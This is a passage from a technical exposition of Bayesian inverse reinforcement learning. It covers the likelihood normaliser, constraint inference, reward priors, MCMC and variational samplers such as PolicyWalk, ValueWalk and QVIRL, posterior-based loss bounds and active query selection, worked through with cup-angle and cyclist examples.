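$$r(s, \theta) = -5\cos\theta\,(s + 1) - \sin\theta\,(\pi/2 - s).$$

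The robot considers two values of $\theta$ and gives each a prior probability of one half. If $\theta = 0$, the reward is $-5(s + 1)$, which is highest when the cup is horizontal. If $\theta = \pi/2$, the reward is $-(\pi/2 - s)$, which is highest when the cup is vertical. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that the teacher wants the cup horizontal and demonstrates exactly that ($s = 0$).

This demonstration is the best possible one under $\theta = 0$ and the worst possible one under $\theta = \pi/2$. Yet its reward is −5 under $\theta = 0$ and only $-\pi/2 = -1.57$ under $\theta = \pi/2$, so the numerators are $e^{-5} = 0.0067$ and $e^{-1.57} = 0.208$. A robot that stops here gives the true reward a probability of

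$$\frac{0.0067}{0.0067 + 0.208} = 0.03.$$

The angles form a continuous range, so each normaliser is an integral:

$$Z(0) = \int_0^{\pi/2} e^{-5(s+1)}\,ds = \frac{e^{-5}\,(1 - e^{-5\pi/2})}{5} = 0.00135,$$

$$Z(\pi/2) = \int_0^{\pi/2} e^{-(\pi/2 - s)}\,ds = 1 - e^{-\pi/2} = 0.792.$$

Dividing each numerator by its own normaliser gives the likelihoods. They are densities over angles, so they can exceed 1.

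| | $\theta = 0$ (horizontal) | $\theta = \pi/2$ (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the demonstration | −5 | −1.57 |
| Numerator | 0.0067 | 0.208 |
| $Z(\theta)$ | 0.00135 | 0.792 |
| Likelihood | 5.00 | 0.262 |
| Posterior without $Z$ | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Posterior with $Z$ | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With the normaliser, the true reward has posterior probability $5.00/(5.00 + 0.262) = 0.95$. Every angle scores badly under $\theta = 0$, but the demonstrated angle scores best.

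The robot that drops $Z$ would still be wrong with a more reliable teacher or more data. For any angle $s$, the reward under $\theta = 0$ is lower than the reward under $\theta = \pi/2$ by $3.43 + 6s$, so this robot always favours the vertical cup, and a higher $\beta$ only makes it more confident. At $\beta = 5$ it gives the true reward a probability of about 4 in 100 million, while the exact calculation gives 0.9999. Hoegerman and Losey show that the posterior for $K$ independent demonstrations divides by $Z(\theta)^K$, so a learner that leaves out $Z$ repeats the error with each demonstration. After three horizontal demonstrations at $\beta = 1$, the robot without $Z$ gives the true reward a probability of 0.00003, while the exact posterior gives 0.9999.

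Much of the error from omitting $Z$ in this example comes from a constant. The reward $-5(s+1)$ equals $-5s - 5$, and the constant −5 shifts every angle's reward equally, just as adding 100 to all the cyclist's routes did. This shift has no bearing on behaviour, but a learner that ignores the normaliser still draws conclusions from it. Removing the constant changes the answer without $Z$ from 0.03 to 0.83 and leaves the answer with $Z$ at 0.95.

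The rest of the error comes from the difference in steepness between the two rewards. With the constant removed, the robot without $Z$ favours the horizontal cup only for demonstrations below 15 degrees. With the exact calculation, it does so up to 28 degrees. The steeper reward concentrates the teacher's choices near the horizontal, so its normaliser is smaller, and omitting $Z$ understates how well that reward predicts angles between 15 and 28 degrees.

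### When leaving out the normaliser does no harm

Hoegerman and Losey give two propositions about when a learner can ignore $Z$. The first covers the case where $Z$ has the same value for every $\theta$. The constant $1/Z$ then appears in both the numerator of the posterior and its denominator, the evidence $P(D)$, so it cancels. They point out that several earlier methods used MCMC to avoid computing the evidence but didn't explicitly account for $Z(\theta)$, which cancels only in special problems.

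Their second proposition is meant to identify those special problems when the reward is linear. It states that if $R(\xi, \theta) = \theta \cdot f_\xi$ and $\theta$ is a unit vector, then $Z$ does not depend on $\theta$ if and only if the set of feature vectors is a sphere centred at zero, but neither direction is quite right as stated.

Take a sphere of radius $\rho$ in three dimensions, with trajectories spread evenly over it, and let $u$ be the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and a feature vector. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) works out the integral for any number of dimensions by switching to this variable. In three dimensions, $u$ is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, so the average score is

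$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} e^{\beta\rho u}\,du = \frac{\sinh(\beta\rho)}{\beta\rho}.$$

This average does not depend on the direction of $\theta$, and $Z$ is the average times a constant, so the learner can ignore $Z$. This requires the trajectories to be spread evenly. If a circle of radius 1 has twice as many trajectories per degree in the right half as in the left, the feature vectors still cover the full circle, but $Z$ at $\beta = 1$ is 46% larger when $\theta$ points right than when it points left.

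A uniformly filled ball also works, so the claim that *only* a sphere does is too strong. The ball is a collection of nested spheres. Each sphere's contribution is the same whichever way $\theta$ points, so the ball's is too. For a ball of radius 1 at $\beta = 1$, the average score is 1.104 in every direction, compared with 1.175 for the sphere alone. According to the paper's proof, every trajectory must have another that scores the same under a different $\theta$, and only a sphere allows this. A ball allows it too, because $\theta \cdot f$ covers the same range of values in every direction.

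The normaliser $Z$ does not depend on $\theta$'s direction if the density of feature vectors is rotationally symmetric, meaning that rotating the whole cloud of vectors about zero leaves it unchanged. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) shows that such a vector is a random length times an independent, uniformly random direction, which is the general form of the nested-spheres picture. Symmetry is also necessary for $Z$ to be independent of $\theta$'s direction at every $\beta$, at least when the features are bounded. This follows from a theorem in *A Proof of the Herschel-Maxwell Theorem* (2017) about the characteristic function, which resembles $Z$ but has an imaginary number in the exponent. At a single $\beta$, an asymmetric cloud could still give equal normalisers in all directions by coincidence.

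The same paper lists properties that every rotationally symmetric distribution with finite variance must have, which makes them a convenient test. Over the choice set, all features must have the same distribution, a mean of zero and no correlation with each other. The cup's reward is linear, with weights $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ and features $-5(s+1)$ and $-(\pi/2 - s)$. These features meet none of these conditions. Their means are −8.9 and −0.8, the first varies five times as much as the second, and they are perfectly negatively correlated. Subtracting the means fixes only one of these problems. The robot without $Z$ then gives the true reward a probability of 0.99, which is overconfident because the exact value is 0.95.

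The condition is hard to meet in practice because features such as height above a table or distance travelled are never negative, vary by different amounts and tend to rise and fall together. Hoegerman and Losey attribute the difficulty to feature vectors differing in length between trajectories, but the ball example shows that varying length alone does not violate the condition. Their practical conclusion still holds, and in their simulated tasks the learner that ignored $Z$ was the least accurate.

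### Inferring constraints from the paths nobody took

So far the choice set has stayed fixed while the reward varied. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) instead take the reward as known and infer which trajectories the demonstrator was not allowed to choose. They define a constraint as a state, action or feature that the demonstrator must avoid. For example, a general model of cars might include speeds up to 500 km/h, although the observed drivers must stay below 100 km/h.

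Let $C$ be a set of constraints, and $Z(C)$ the sum of scores over the trajectories that $C$ still allows. The probability of $N$ independent demonstrations is then

$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{i=1}^{N} \exp(\beta R(\xi_i))$$

if all of them obey $C$, and zero otherwise. The product doesn't depend on $C$, so constraints affect the likelihood only through the normaliser. If the unconstrained model gives the forbidden trajectories a total probability of $p$, forbidding them shrinks $Z$ by a factor of $1 - p$ and multiplies the likelihood by $1/(1 - p)^N$. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out anything the demonstrator did.

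Suppose an onlooker knows that the cyclist's rewards are 2 for the park, 1 for the canal and 0 for the road, and sees her take the canal every evening. One explanation is that the park is closed.

| Closed | $Z(C)$ | Probability of the canal | Likelihood gain, one ride | Likelihood gain, ten rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.11 | 0.24 | 1 | 1 |
| Road | 10.11 | 0.27 | 1.10 | 2.6 |
| Park | 3.72 | 0.73 | 2.99 | 57,000 |
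| Park and road | 2.72 | 1.00 | 4.09 | 1.3 million |

Her absence from the park is strong evidence of a closure because she would usually go there if she could. She would rarely take the road even if it were open, so her absence from it is weak evidence.

The last row shows a problem with choosing constraints by likelihood alone. Forbidding an unused trajectory can never lower the likelihood, so the highest likelihood always comes from forbidding everything the demonstrator didn't do. Scobee and Sastry instead add constraints one at a time, each forbidding the single state, action or feature whose removal eliminates the most remaining probability. With $i$ constraints, this procedure is guaranteed to eliminate at least $1 - ((i-1)/i)^i$ of the probability that the best set of $i$ constraints would, which is never less than about 63%. It stops when the next constraint would do too little to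 reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed distribution of trajectories and the model's predictions. This divergence is a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another.

They chose this measure because it does not grow with the number of demonstrations, but as a result the rule does not account for how much evidence there is. For the cyclist, closing the park reduces the divergence by 1.09, and closing the road as well reduces it by a further 0.31. Both reductions exceed 0.1, the threshold they found to work well in their simulations, so the procedure would classify both routes as closed after a single ride along the canal. An onlooker who computed a posterior would be more cautious. If the onlooker gave a park closure a prior probability of 1% and considered no other closures, one canal ride would raise that probability to 3% and ten would raise it to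 99.8%.

The method did well in a simulated 9-by-9 grid, using 100 demonstrations sampled from an agent that faced hidden constraints. It recovered constraints of all three types but missed a ban on one diagonal move, which the agent would almost never have made anyway. It inferred fewer false constraints when given more demonstrations. The researchers also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Using a reward learned from walks across the same space when it was empty, the method inferred from the volunteers' detours that there was an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells, since those were enough to make visits to the others unlikely, and it wrongly marked three cells outside the obstacle.

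Both tests depended on knowing the reward. Without it, the onlooker couldn't tell whether the cyclist avoids the park because it is closed or because she dislikes it, because a very low reward for the park removes its term from $Z$ just as a closure does. The method also requires every demonstration to obey the constraint, so if even one person stepped over the obstacle, the method couldn't mark the cells they crossed as forbidden.

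In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to learn rewards and constraints together from demonstrators with different preferences. They assume $K$ types of demonstrator who share the constraints $C$ but have their own reward weights $w_k$, so each type has its own normaliser $Z(C, w_k)$. The demonstrations aren't labelled by type, so the algorithm estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each type. It then updates each type's weights with the feature-matching gradient and adds to $C$ the unvisited states whose removal most raises the overall likelihood.

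Variety among the demonstrators can help to separate bans from tastes, because most of the evidence for a ban comes from people who would have wanted the forbidden option. If nobody rides through the park, each ride by someone with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for park, canal and road multiplies the odds that the park is closed by 2.99, compared with 1.10 for someone with the opposite tastes.

The test used small grids, with ten trajectories from an agent that prefers grass and ten from one that prefers rocks. Water was forbidden to both. The algorithm found the water tiles, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that neither agent had visited. Removing an unvisited state lowers every type's normaliser or leaves it unchanged, so only the stopping threshold, not agreement between the types, can prevent such mistakes.

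On a 5-by-5 grid, Shah and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.027 in the recovered constraints, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type. However, when they restricted their own algorithm to one type and ran it on mixed demonstrations, its error also averaged 0.027 over 50 runs. With two types it averaged 0.023, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. This suggests that most of the improvement over the earlier methods does not come from modelling several types. One possible reason for the improvement is that their algorithm learns the reward weights, which the faster of the two earlier methods takes as given.

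## Forming and sampling the posterior over rewards

With two or three candidate rewards, a learner can compute every term of Bayes' rule. Reward parameters are usually continuous, though, and there may be dozens of them, so the learner needs a formula for the posterior and a way to draw samples from it. If a person gives $K$ independent demonstrations $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_K$, their likelihoods multiply:

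$$P(\theta \mid D) = \frac{1}{P(D)} \cdot \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{K} R(\xi_i, \theta)\right) P(\theta)}{Z(\theta)^K}.$$

This formula has two normalising constants, which are easy to confuse. Each candidate reward has its own normaliser $Z(\theta)$, whereas all of them share the same evidence $P(D)$. When an MCMC walk at $\theta$ considers moving to $\theta'$, it needs the ratio

$$\frac{P(\theta' \mid D)}{P(\theta \mid D)} = \exp\left(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{K} [R(\xi_i, \theta') - R(\xi_i, \theta)]\right) \cdot \frac{P(\theta')}{P(\theta)} \cdot \left(\frac{Z(\theta)}{Z(\theta')}\right)^K.$$

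The acceptance ratio still contains $Z$ after the evidence cancels. Suppose the cyclist rode a total of 13 km on car-free paths over her ten evenings, and the walk proposes raising the weight on those kilometres from 0.47 to 1. With $\beta = 1$ and a flat prior, the exponential factor is $e^{13 \times 0.53} = 982$. The normaliser is 5.16 at the old weight and 11.11 at the new one, so the normaliser factor is $(5.16/11.11)^{10} = 0.00047$. The product of the two factors is 0.46, which is the probability that the walk moves. If $Z(\theta)$ is too hard to compute, the learner needs a different kind of sampler.

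In Ramachandran and Amir's action-level model, the sum over actions is easy to compute, but the Q-values inside it are hard because each one depends on the rewards of everything that could follow.

### What the prior contributes

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) lists uniform, Gaussian and Beta priors as the ones Ramachandran and Amir proposed. A uniform prior gives equal probability density to all rewards within some bounds, and a Gaussian prior gives more to rewards near its centre. A Beta prior covers a bounded range and can put most of its probability near the two ends, which suits tasks where a few goal states have high reward and the rest have very little. A Laplacian prior, which is a type of sparse prior, has a sharp peak at zero, so it suits tasks where one expects most features not to matter.

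The table shows the most probable weight on car-free kilometres at $\beta = 1$ for the cyclist's ten mixed rides above and for ten rides that all go through the park.

| Prior on the weight | Mixed rides | Always the park |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −5 to 5 | 0.47 | 5 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Laplacian, scale 1 | 0.30 | 2.4 |
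| Laplacian, scale 0.25 | 0 | 1.1 |

The uniform prior and the wider Gaussian give similar answers after the mixed rides, but not after ten rides through the park, because there the likelihood keeps rising with the weight and only the prior limits the answer. The uniform prior's answer of 5 is the bound that the modeller chose. A flat prior with no bounds would not give a posterior here, because the likelihood approaches 1 as the weight grows, so the area under it is infinite and cannot be rescaled to 1.

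With the narrow Laplacian prior, the most probable weight after the mixed rides is exactly zero. At zero, the rides contribute an upward gradient of 3, which is smaller than the prior's opposing gradient of $1/0.25 = 4$. Ten park rides contribute a gradient of 10, which is large enough to move the most probable weight above zero. In both cases the posterior still spreads over other weights, so a learner that samples from it will rarely draw a weight of exactly zero.

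Priors can also fix the scale of the reward. Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1, which rules out the all-zero reward and makes losses comparable between candidate rewards.

### PolicyWalk, one step at a time

The sampler that Ramachandran and Amir introduced is called PolicyWalk. It walks over a grid of reward vectors, each of which lists one reward per state, and carries the optimal policy along with the current reward. Each step goes as follows:

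1. **Propose.** Pick a neighbouring reward vector at random, one that raises or lowers a single state's reward by one grid spacing.
2. **Re-plan if needed.** Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed reward. If some action now beats the policy's own action in any state, the policy is out of date, so find the new optimal policy and its Q-values.
3. **Accept or reject.** Multiply the likelihood by the prior for the proposed reward, and divide by the same product for the current one. This ratio decides whether the walk moves, by the usual MCMC rule.
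4. **Record** the reward where the walk now stands, even if it hasn't moved, and start again.

For the cyclist, lowering the park's reward from −1 to −2 changes the Q-values, but the park is still the better choice, so the walk can keep its policy. It has to re-plan only if the park's reward falls below the road's −4.

For the third step, take one state with two actions and a person who has chosen there ten times, eight times for the first action. Suppose that the current reward gives the first action a Q-value 1 higher than the second, and that the proposed reward would widen this gap to 2. With $\alpha = 1$, the model's probability of the first action is $1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.731$ at the current reward and $1/(1 + e^{-2}) = 0.881$ at the proposed one. With a flat prior, the ratio is

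$$\frac{0.881^8 \times 0.119^2}{0.731^8 \times 0.269^2} = \frac{0.00515}{0.00590} = 0.87.$$

The walk draws a random number between 0 and 1 and moves if the number is below 0.87. The likelihood is highest at a gap of $\log 4 = 1.39$, where the model predicts the first action exactly 80% of the time. A gap of 2 is only slightly further from this peak than a gap of 1, so the walk should spend nearly as much time at 2 as at 1. It would accept a proposed gap of 4 only 5% of the time, because that gap makes the two choices of the second action very unlikely.

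That arithmetic took the gaps as given. PolicyWalk has to work them out from the rewards, and this is where its time goes. The Bellman equation, which relates each Q-value to those of the states that follow, is

$$Q^*(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a').$$

The unknown Q-values appear on both sides of the Bellman optimality equation, and on one side they are inside a maximum. If states can recur, the sampler therefore has to solve for all the Q-values together. Changing the reward of one state can alter Q-values everywhere. Brown and Niekum note that starting from the previous policy usually makes the new solution quick to find, since neighbouring rewards tend to have similar optimal policies. But the walk needs very many steps, because each step changes a single number and successive samples are nearly identical.

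### Walking through Q-values instead

The Bellman equation is much easier to use in the other direction. Rearranged, it gives the reward directly:

$$R(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a').$$

Given a proposed set of Q-values, every term on the right-hand side is known. At the cyclist's office, heading for the park has a Q-value of 6.93, and the expected discounted value of what follows is also 6.93, so the reward for the action is 0. If a sampler changed only that Q-value, to 7.5, a single subtraction, 7.5 − 6.93, would give the new reward of 0.57.

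*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, a sampler built on this idea. ValueWalk proposes Q-values, uses them to compute the likelihood, and then computes the rewards they imply to evaluate the prior. Because the prior is a density over rewards but the sampler moves through Q-values, the method also multiplies the prior by a determinant that corrects for how the conversion stretches or shrinks volumes. In practice, omitting this correction made no significant difference to the samples.

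The calculation is also easy to differentiate if a soft maximum replaces the hard one. ValueWalk can therefore use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC that uses the slope of the posterior to propose distant but still probable points. Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk and with a version of PolicyWalk that also uses HMC. The table gives the seconds each method needed per effective sample, which is as much information as one independent draw from the posterior provides.

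| Method | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, PolicyWalk would take almost three days to draw a thousand effective samples, while ValueWalk would take 13 minutes. Better proposals account for a factor of 13 in this speedup, and the move to Q-values for a further factor of 24. On the 9-state grid, the rewards that PolicyWalk and ValueWalk sampled did not differ significantly in statistical tests, so the speedup did not come from sampling a different distribution.

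In that grid, each episode ended at the goal, which had a reward of 10, and a hazard next to it had a reward of −30. After 50 steps of demonstration, the posterior samples included both positive and mildly negative rewards for the goal, a range that a single best reward would hide. An expert might go to the goal because its reward is positive, or because ending the episode avoids further negative rewards in other states. The goal's reward was negative only in samples where other states' rewards were negative too, and separate error bars for each state would not show this link.

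The expert never entered the hazard, yet ValueWalk's posterior correctly placed the hazard's reward far below zero. ValueWalk had a model of the environment's transitions, so its inference could take into account that the expert went around the hazard when a route through it was available. AVRIL, a faster method that Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, ran without such a model and estimated the hazard's reward to be no lower than that of most other states. Bajgar and colleagues point out that ValueWalk would have the same problem without a model of the environment.

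For problems with continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that approximates the Q-values. On three simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, it reached near-expert performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL. But training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. In these tests, ValueWalk also replaced the average over possible next states with the single next state recorded in the data, so it sampled from an approximation to the posterior.

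### Fitting a distribution to the Q-values

AVRIL is fast because it uses variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, until it is as close as possible to the posterior. This optimisation replaces a long random walk. However, AVRIL keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values and ties the rewards to it. Since the Q-values are uncertain, this makes the rewards look far more certain than they are.

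Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit a distribution to the Q-values themselves. For each state and action, a neural network in their method, QVIRL, outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a vector that determines how strongly this Q-value correlates with others. The correlations matter because the demonstrations reveal only differences between Q-values in the same state. If all of them could be 5 higher without changing the person's choices, they are uncertain together. Training minimises

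$$-\sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log p(a \mid s) + \text{KL}\big(q(R) \,\|\, P(R)\big),$$

where $p(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the demonstrated action, averaged over the uncertain Q-values, and $q(R)$ is the distribution over rewards that those Q-values imply. The first term rewards good predictions of the demonstrations. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, which penalises any departure that the demonstrations don't justify.

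Neither term has an exact formula. The reward depends on the maximum of several Q-values, and the maximum of Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses an approximation from 1961 that takes the maximum of two variables at a time and replaces each result with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. It uses a different approximation for the average in $p(a \mid s)$.

To measure the error these shortcuts introduce, Bajgar and colleagues ran the method on 100 random 64-state grids, with five short demonstrations each, and used ValueWalk's samples as the reference posterior.

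| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward (random = 0, optimal = 100) | 75 | 71 | −22 |

QVIRL's 90% intervals contain the true reward about 90% of the time. AVRIL's contain it only about half the time, even though the researchers tuned its main setting on separate grids to match the reference as closely as possible. Because the simulated experts followed the noisy-rational model, the test measures how well each method approximates a correct posterior, not how well it works for people who choose in some other way.

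QVIRL is also the first Bayesian method of this kind to train from raw pixels. It learned from 20 demonstrations each of Pong and Space Invaders, played by a trained program. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that returns a single estimate. It predicted unseen expert actions much better than IQ-Learn did. No reference posterior exists for these games, so it is unknown whether QVIRL's intervals remain accurate at this scale. One reason to doubt it is that, outside small grids, the method trains on batches of data and needs an extra setting to weigh the prior against the demonstrations, and a different weight would make the posterior wider or narrower.

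### Estimating the likelihood from other people's behaviour

*KD-BIRL* avoids planning by discarding the noisy-rational formula altogether. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, assume that the learner has already watched experts on several training tasks and knows what reward each of them was pursuing. To judge how likely a new expert's behaviour is under a candidate reward, the learner looks up how experts with similar rewards behaved. With training examples $(s_j, a_j, R_j)$, the estimate is

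$$\hat{p}(s, a \mid R) = \sum_j w_j(R)\, k\big((s, a), (s_j, a_j)\big), \qquad w_j(R) = \frac{k'(R, R_j)}{\sum_l k'(R, R_l)}.$$

The functions $k$ and $k'$, called kernels, measure similarity and fall towards zero as distance increases. Suppose one group of cyclists known to prefer calm takes the park on 80% of evenings, and an equally large group known to be in a hurry takes it on 30%. For a candidate reward halfway between the two groups' rewards, each group gets a weight of 0.5, and the estimated probability of taking the park is 55%. For a candidate close enough to the calm group's reward to give that group a weight of 0.9, the estimate is 75%.

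The denominator here sums similarities between rewards, not the scores of unchosen trajectories. The person's alternatives affect the estimate only through the records of what other experts did. Mandyam and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is not a properly normalised probability. If $k$ has the same total weight around every training example, the missing factor is equal for all rewards and cancels in the MCMC ratio.

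They prove that the posterior concentrates on rewards that predict the same behaviour as the true one if the training data and the new demonstrations both grow without limit and the training rewards cover the whole space of possible rewards. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and kernel methods need far more data as the number of dimensions grows. On a grid with 25 separate rewards and three training tasks, the posterior mean was highest in the correct corner but wrong for several other states.

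The method did better when a reward had only a few weights. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, the researchers compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features. When the method had training data from four known rewards and fewer than 1,000 examples from the new expert, policies based on rewards sampled from its posterior lost less than AVRIL's. AVRIL still lost more when the researchers gave it a prior built from the same training data. In a hospital, though, the known rewards would have to come from sources such as doctors' written treatment goals, and turning those into numbers is itself a reward-specification problem.

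### Acting on an uncertain reward

A machine that holds a distribution over rewards still has to settle on one policy. If it wants the highest expected return, it can plan for the posterior mean, as Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain. A policy's expected return is the sum, over states and actions, of the reward times the expected discounted number of visits. The visits depend on the policy and the transitions but not on the reward, so averaging the return over the posterior gives

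$$\mathbb{E}_{R \mid D}\Big[\sum_{s,a} \nu^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)\Big] = \sum_{s,a} \nu^\pi(s,a)\, \mathbb{E}[R(s,a) \mid D],$$

where $\nu^\pi(s,a)$ is the number of visits under policy $\pi$. The right-hand side is the return under the mean reward.

Planning for the posterior mean reward can differ sharply from planning for the most probable reward. Suppose the posterior gives 60% probability to a reward function that assigns 2 to a shortcut and 40% to one that assigns it −10, while both assign 1 to the long way. An agent planning for the most probable reward takes the shortcut. Under the mean reward, the shortcut is worth $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 10 = -2.8$, so the agent takes the long way. This calculation assumes that the two reward functions share a scale. If the demonstrations are nearly perfect, they provide little information about scale, and the prior determines how much each candidate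 counts in the average.

For users who care more about bad outcomes than about the average, Brown and Niekum use the posterior to bound how much a given policy might lose. For each sampled reward, they subtract the policy's return from the best achievable return. They then sort these losses and take a high quantile, such as the loss that 95% of the posterior falls below. To allow for the limited number of samples, they go slightly further up the list. With 1,000 samples, a 95% confidence bound on the 95% quantile is the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th. This bound assumes independent samples, but MCMC samples are correlated, so a slowly mixing chain would need a larger allowance.

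On 200 random grids, a single demonstration gave an average bound of 0.94, and the bound held in 98% of trials. An older bound by Syed and Schapire, which uses only the demonstrated feature totals, would need 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee the same figure. But the older guarantee holds whatever the reward is, while Brown and Niekum's depends on the prior and the choice model being right. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, their bounds stayed accurate for rationality parameters above 1 and up to 10. With the parameter at 50, the learner treated the mistakes as deliberate and often underestimated the loss.

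They also gave the method one demonstration of safe driving, in which the car changed lanes at random without hitting anything, and asked it to rank three policies:

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from feature totals | Bound from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

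The bound from feature totals ranks the safe policy worst because that policy uses the lanes so differently from the demonstration. The posterior also reflects that the demonstrator kept turning away from cars it could have hit, so the lane difference matters less.

A machine can also choose its policy to do well in the worst cases. In 64-state grids, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared planning for the mean with maximising the average return over the worst 10% of rewards. With ValueWalk's samples, the cautious policy raised that worst-case average from 59.9 to 62.1 and did no worse under the true reward. With QVIRL's approximation, it barely changed the worst-case average (49.0 to 49.7) and lowered the true return from 70.8 to 66.9. An approximation with a good mean and good 90% intervals can evidently still be too inaccurate in the tails for this purpose.

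### Choosing the next demonstration

The posterior also shows where another demonstration would help most. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute the loss bound for each possible starting state. Their method, ActiveVaR, asks the person what to do in the state with the highest bound, updates the posterior, and repeats until every state's bound falls below a chosen threshold. Earlier methods based on uncertainty about actions had no such rule for when to stop asking. On random grids, ActiveVaR reduced the policy's loss faster than one of them.

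Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out that a high loss from one state may be due to a bad choice much later on the route, so a question about the starting state would miss it. They also show how uncertainty about actions can mislead. One earlier method requests whole trajectories from states where the expert's actions are hard to predict. The researchers tested it on a grid with a "jail" state that no action could leave. All actions there were equally good, so the expert chose at random and stayed unpredictable. The method requested demonstrations from the jail every time and never learned anything useful.

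The paper's own method, PAC-EIG, requests the demonstration expected to reveal the most about errors in the current policy. "PAC" stands for probably approximately correct, meaning that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the policy's expected return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. For every state and alternative action, the method classifies the policy's choice as at least as good as the alternative, worse by less than $\epsilon(1 - \gamma)$, or worse by at least that much. "EIG" stands for expected information gain, which is how much a new demonstration would reduce uncertainty about these labels on average. A rival score, Reward-EIG, measures the expected information gain about the reward itself, so it may favour demonstrations that show exactly how bad lava is, although the policy already avoids it.

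The researchers prove that PAC-EIG reaches its target after a limited number of questions on average. Until it does, some state must exist where the policy has a real chance of being badly wrong, and watching the expert there yields at least

$$\frac{\delta\,(1 - e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon})^2}{4|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}$$

units of information, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Dividing the initial uncertainty by this figure bounds the number of questions. It is the first such guarantee for experts who make mistakes, but it is extremely loose. For 100 states, four actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the bound comes to about 1.5 trillion questions.

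In practice, far fewer questions were enough. One variant of PAC-EIG weights each state by how often the policy visits it. On random 100-state grids with two possible starting points, this variant met the target of $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$ within 50 questions about single states. Plain PAC-EIG did about as well there as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR, so the weighting accounts for the improvement. On grids where the expert could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the new methods. All these experiments used simulated experts whose rationality parameter the learner knew.

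Each of these strategies has to recompute the posterior after every answer, which has limited most of them to small grids. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that, on grids, questions chosen with QVIRL's approximate posterior were nearly as useful as those chosen with ValueWalk's samples, while learning stalled after about ten questions when they were chosen with AVRIL's posterior. On the simulated spacecraft landing, where sampling the full posterior is too slow for choosing questions, choosing them with QVIRL worked clearly better than choosing them at random.

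## Computing the normaliser and sampling without it

Most of the samplers described so far use the action-level choice model, whose normaliser sums over a handful of actions. The trajectory-level model needs a sum over the whole choice set, which grows exponentially with the length of the task. A person who picks one of 4 actions at each of 35 steps has $4^{35}$, or about $10^{21}$, possible action sequences. A computer that scored a billion of them per second would need about 37,000 years to compute $Z(\theta)$ for one reward, and MCMC needs a new value at each step of the chain. Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* when modelling drivers who passed 272 roadside sensors in Fortaleza, Brazil. They note that listing all trajectories is often infeasible and, if the set is infinite, impossible.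 A learner therefore has to find a faster way to compute the sum, estimate it, or use a sampler in which it cancels.

### Exact sums in small, known worlds

The shortcut relies on the fact that trajectories share many of their parts. Take the cyclist's pond again, with a reward of 1 for entering the park, 1 for either side of the pond and 1.5 for the road. Both park routes contain the factor $e^1$ for entering the park, so at $\beta = 1$ the learner can take it outside the sum:

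$$Z = e^1(e^1 + e^1) + e^{1.5} = 19.3.$$

Factoring saves almost no computation with one pond. Ten ponds in a row would give 1,024 park routes, but the same factoring would leave only ten sums of two terms each to compute.

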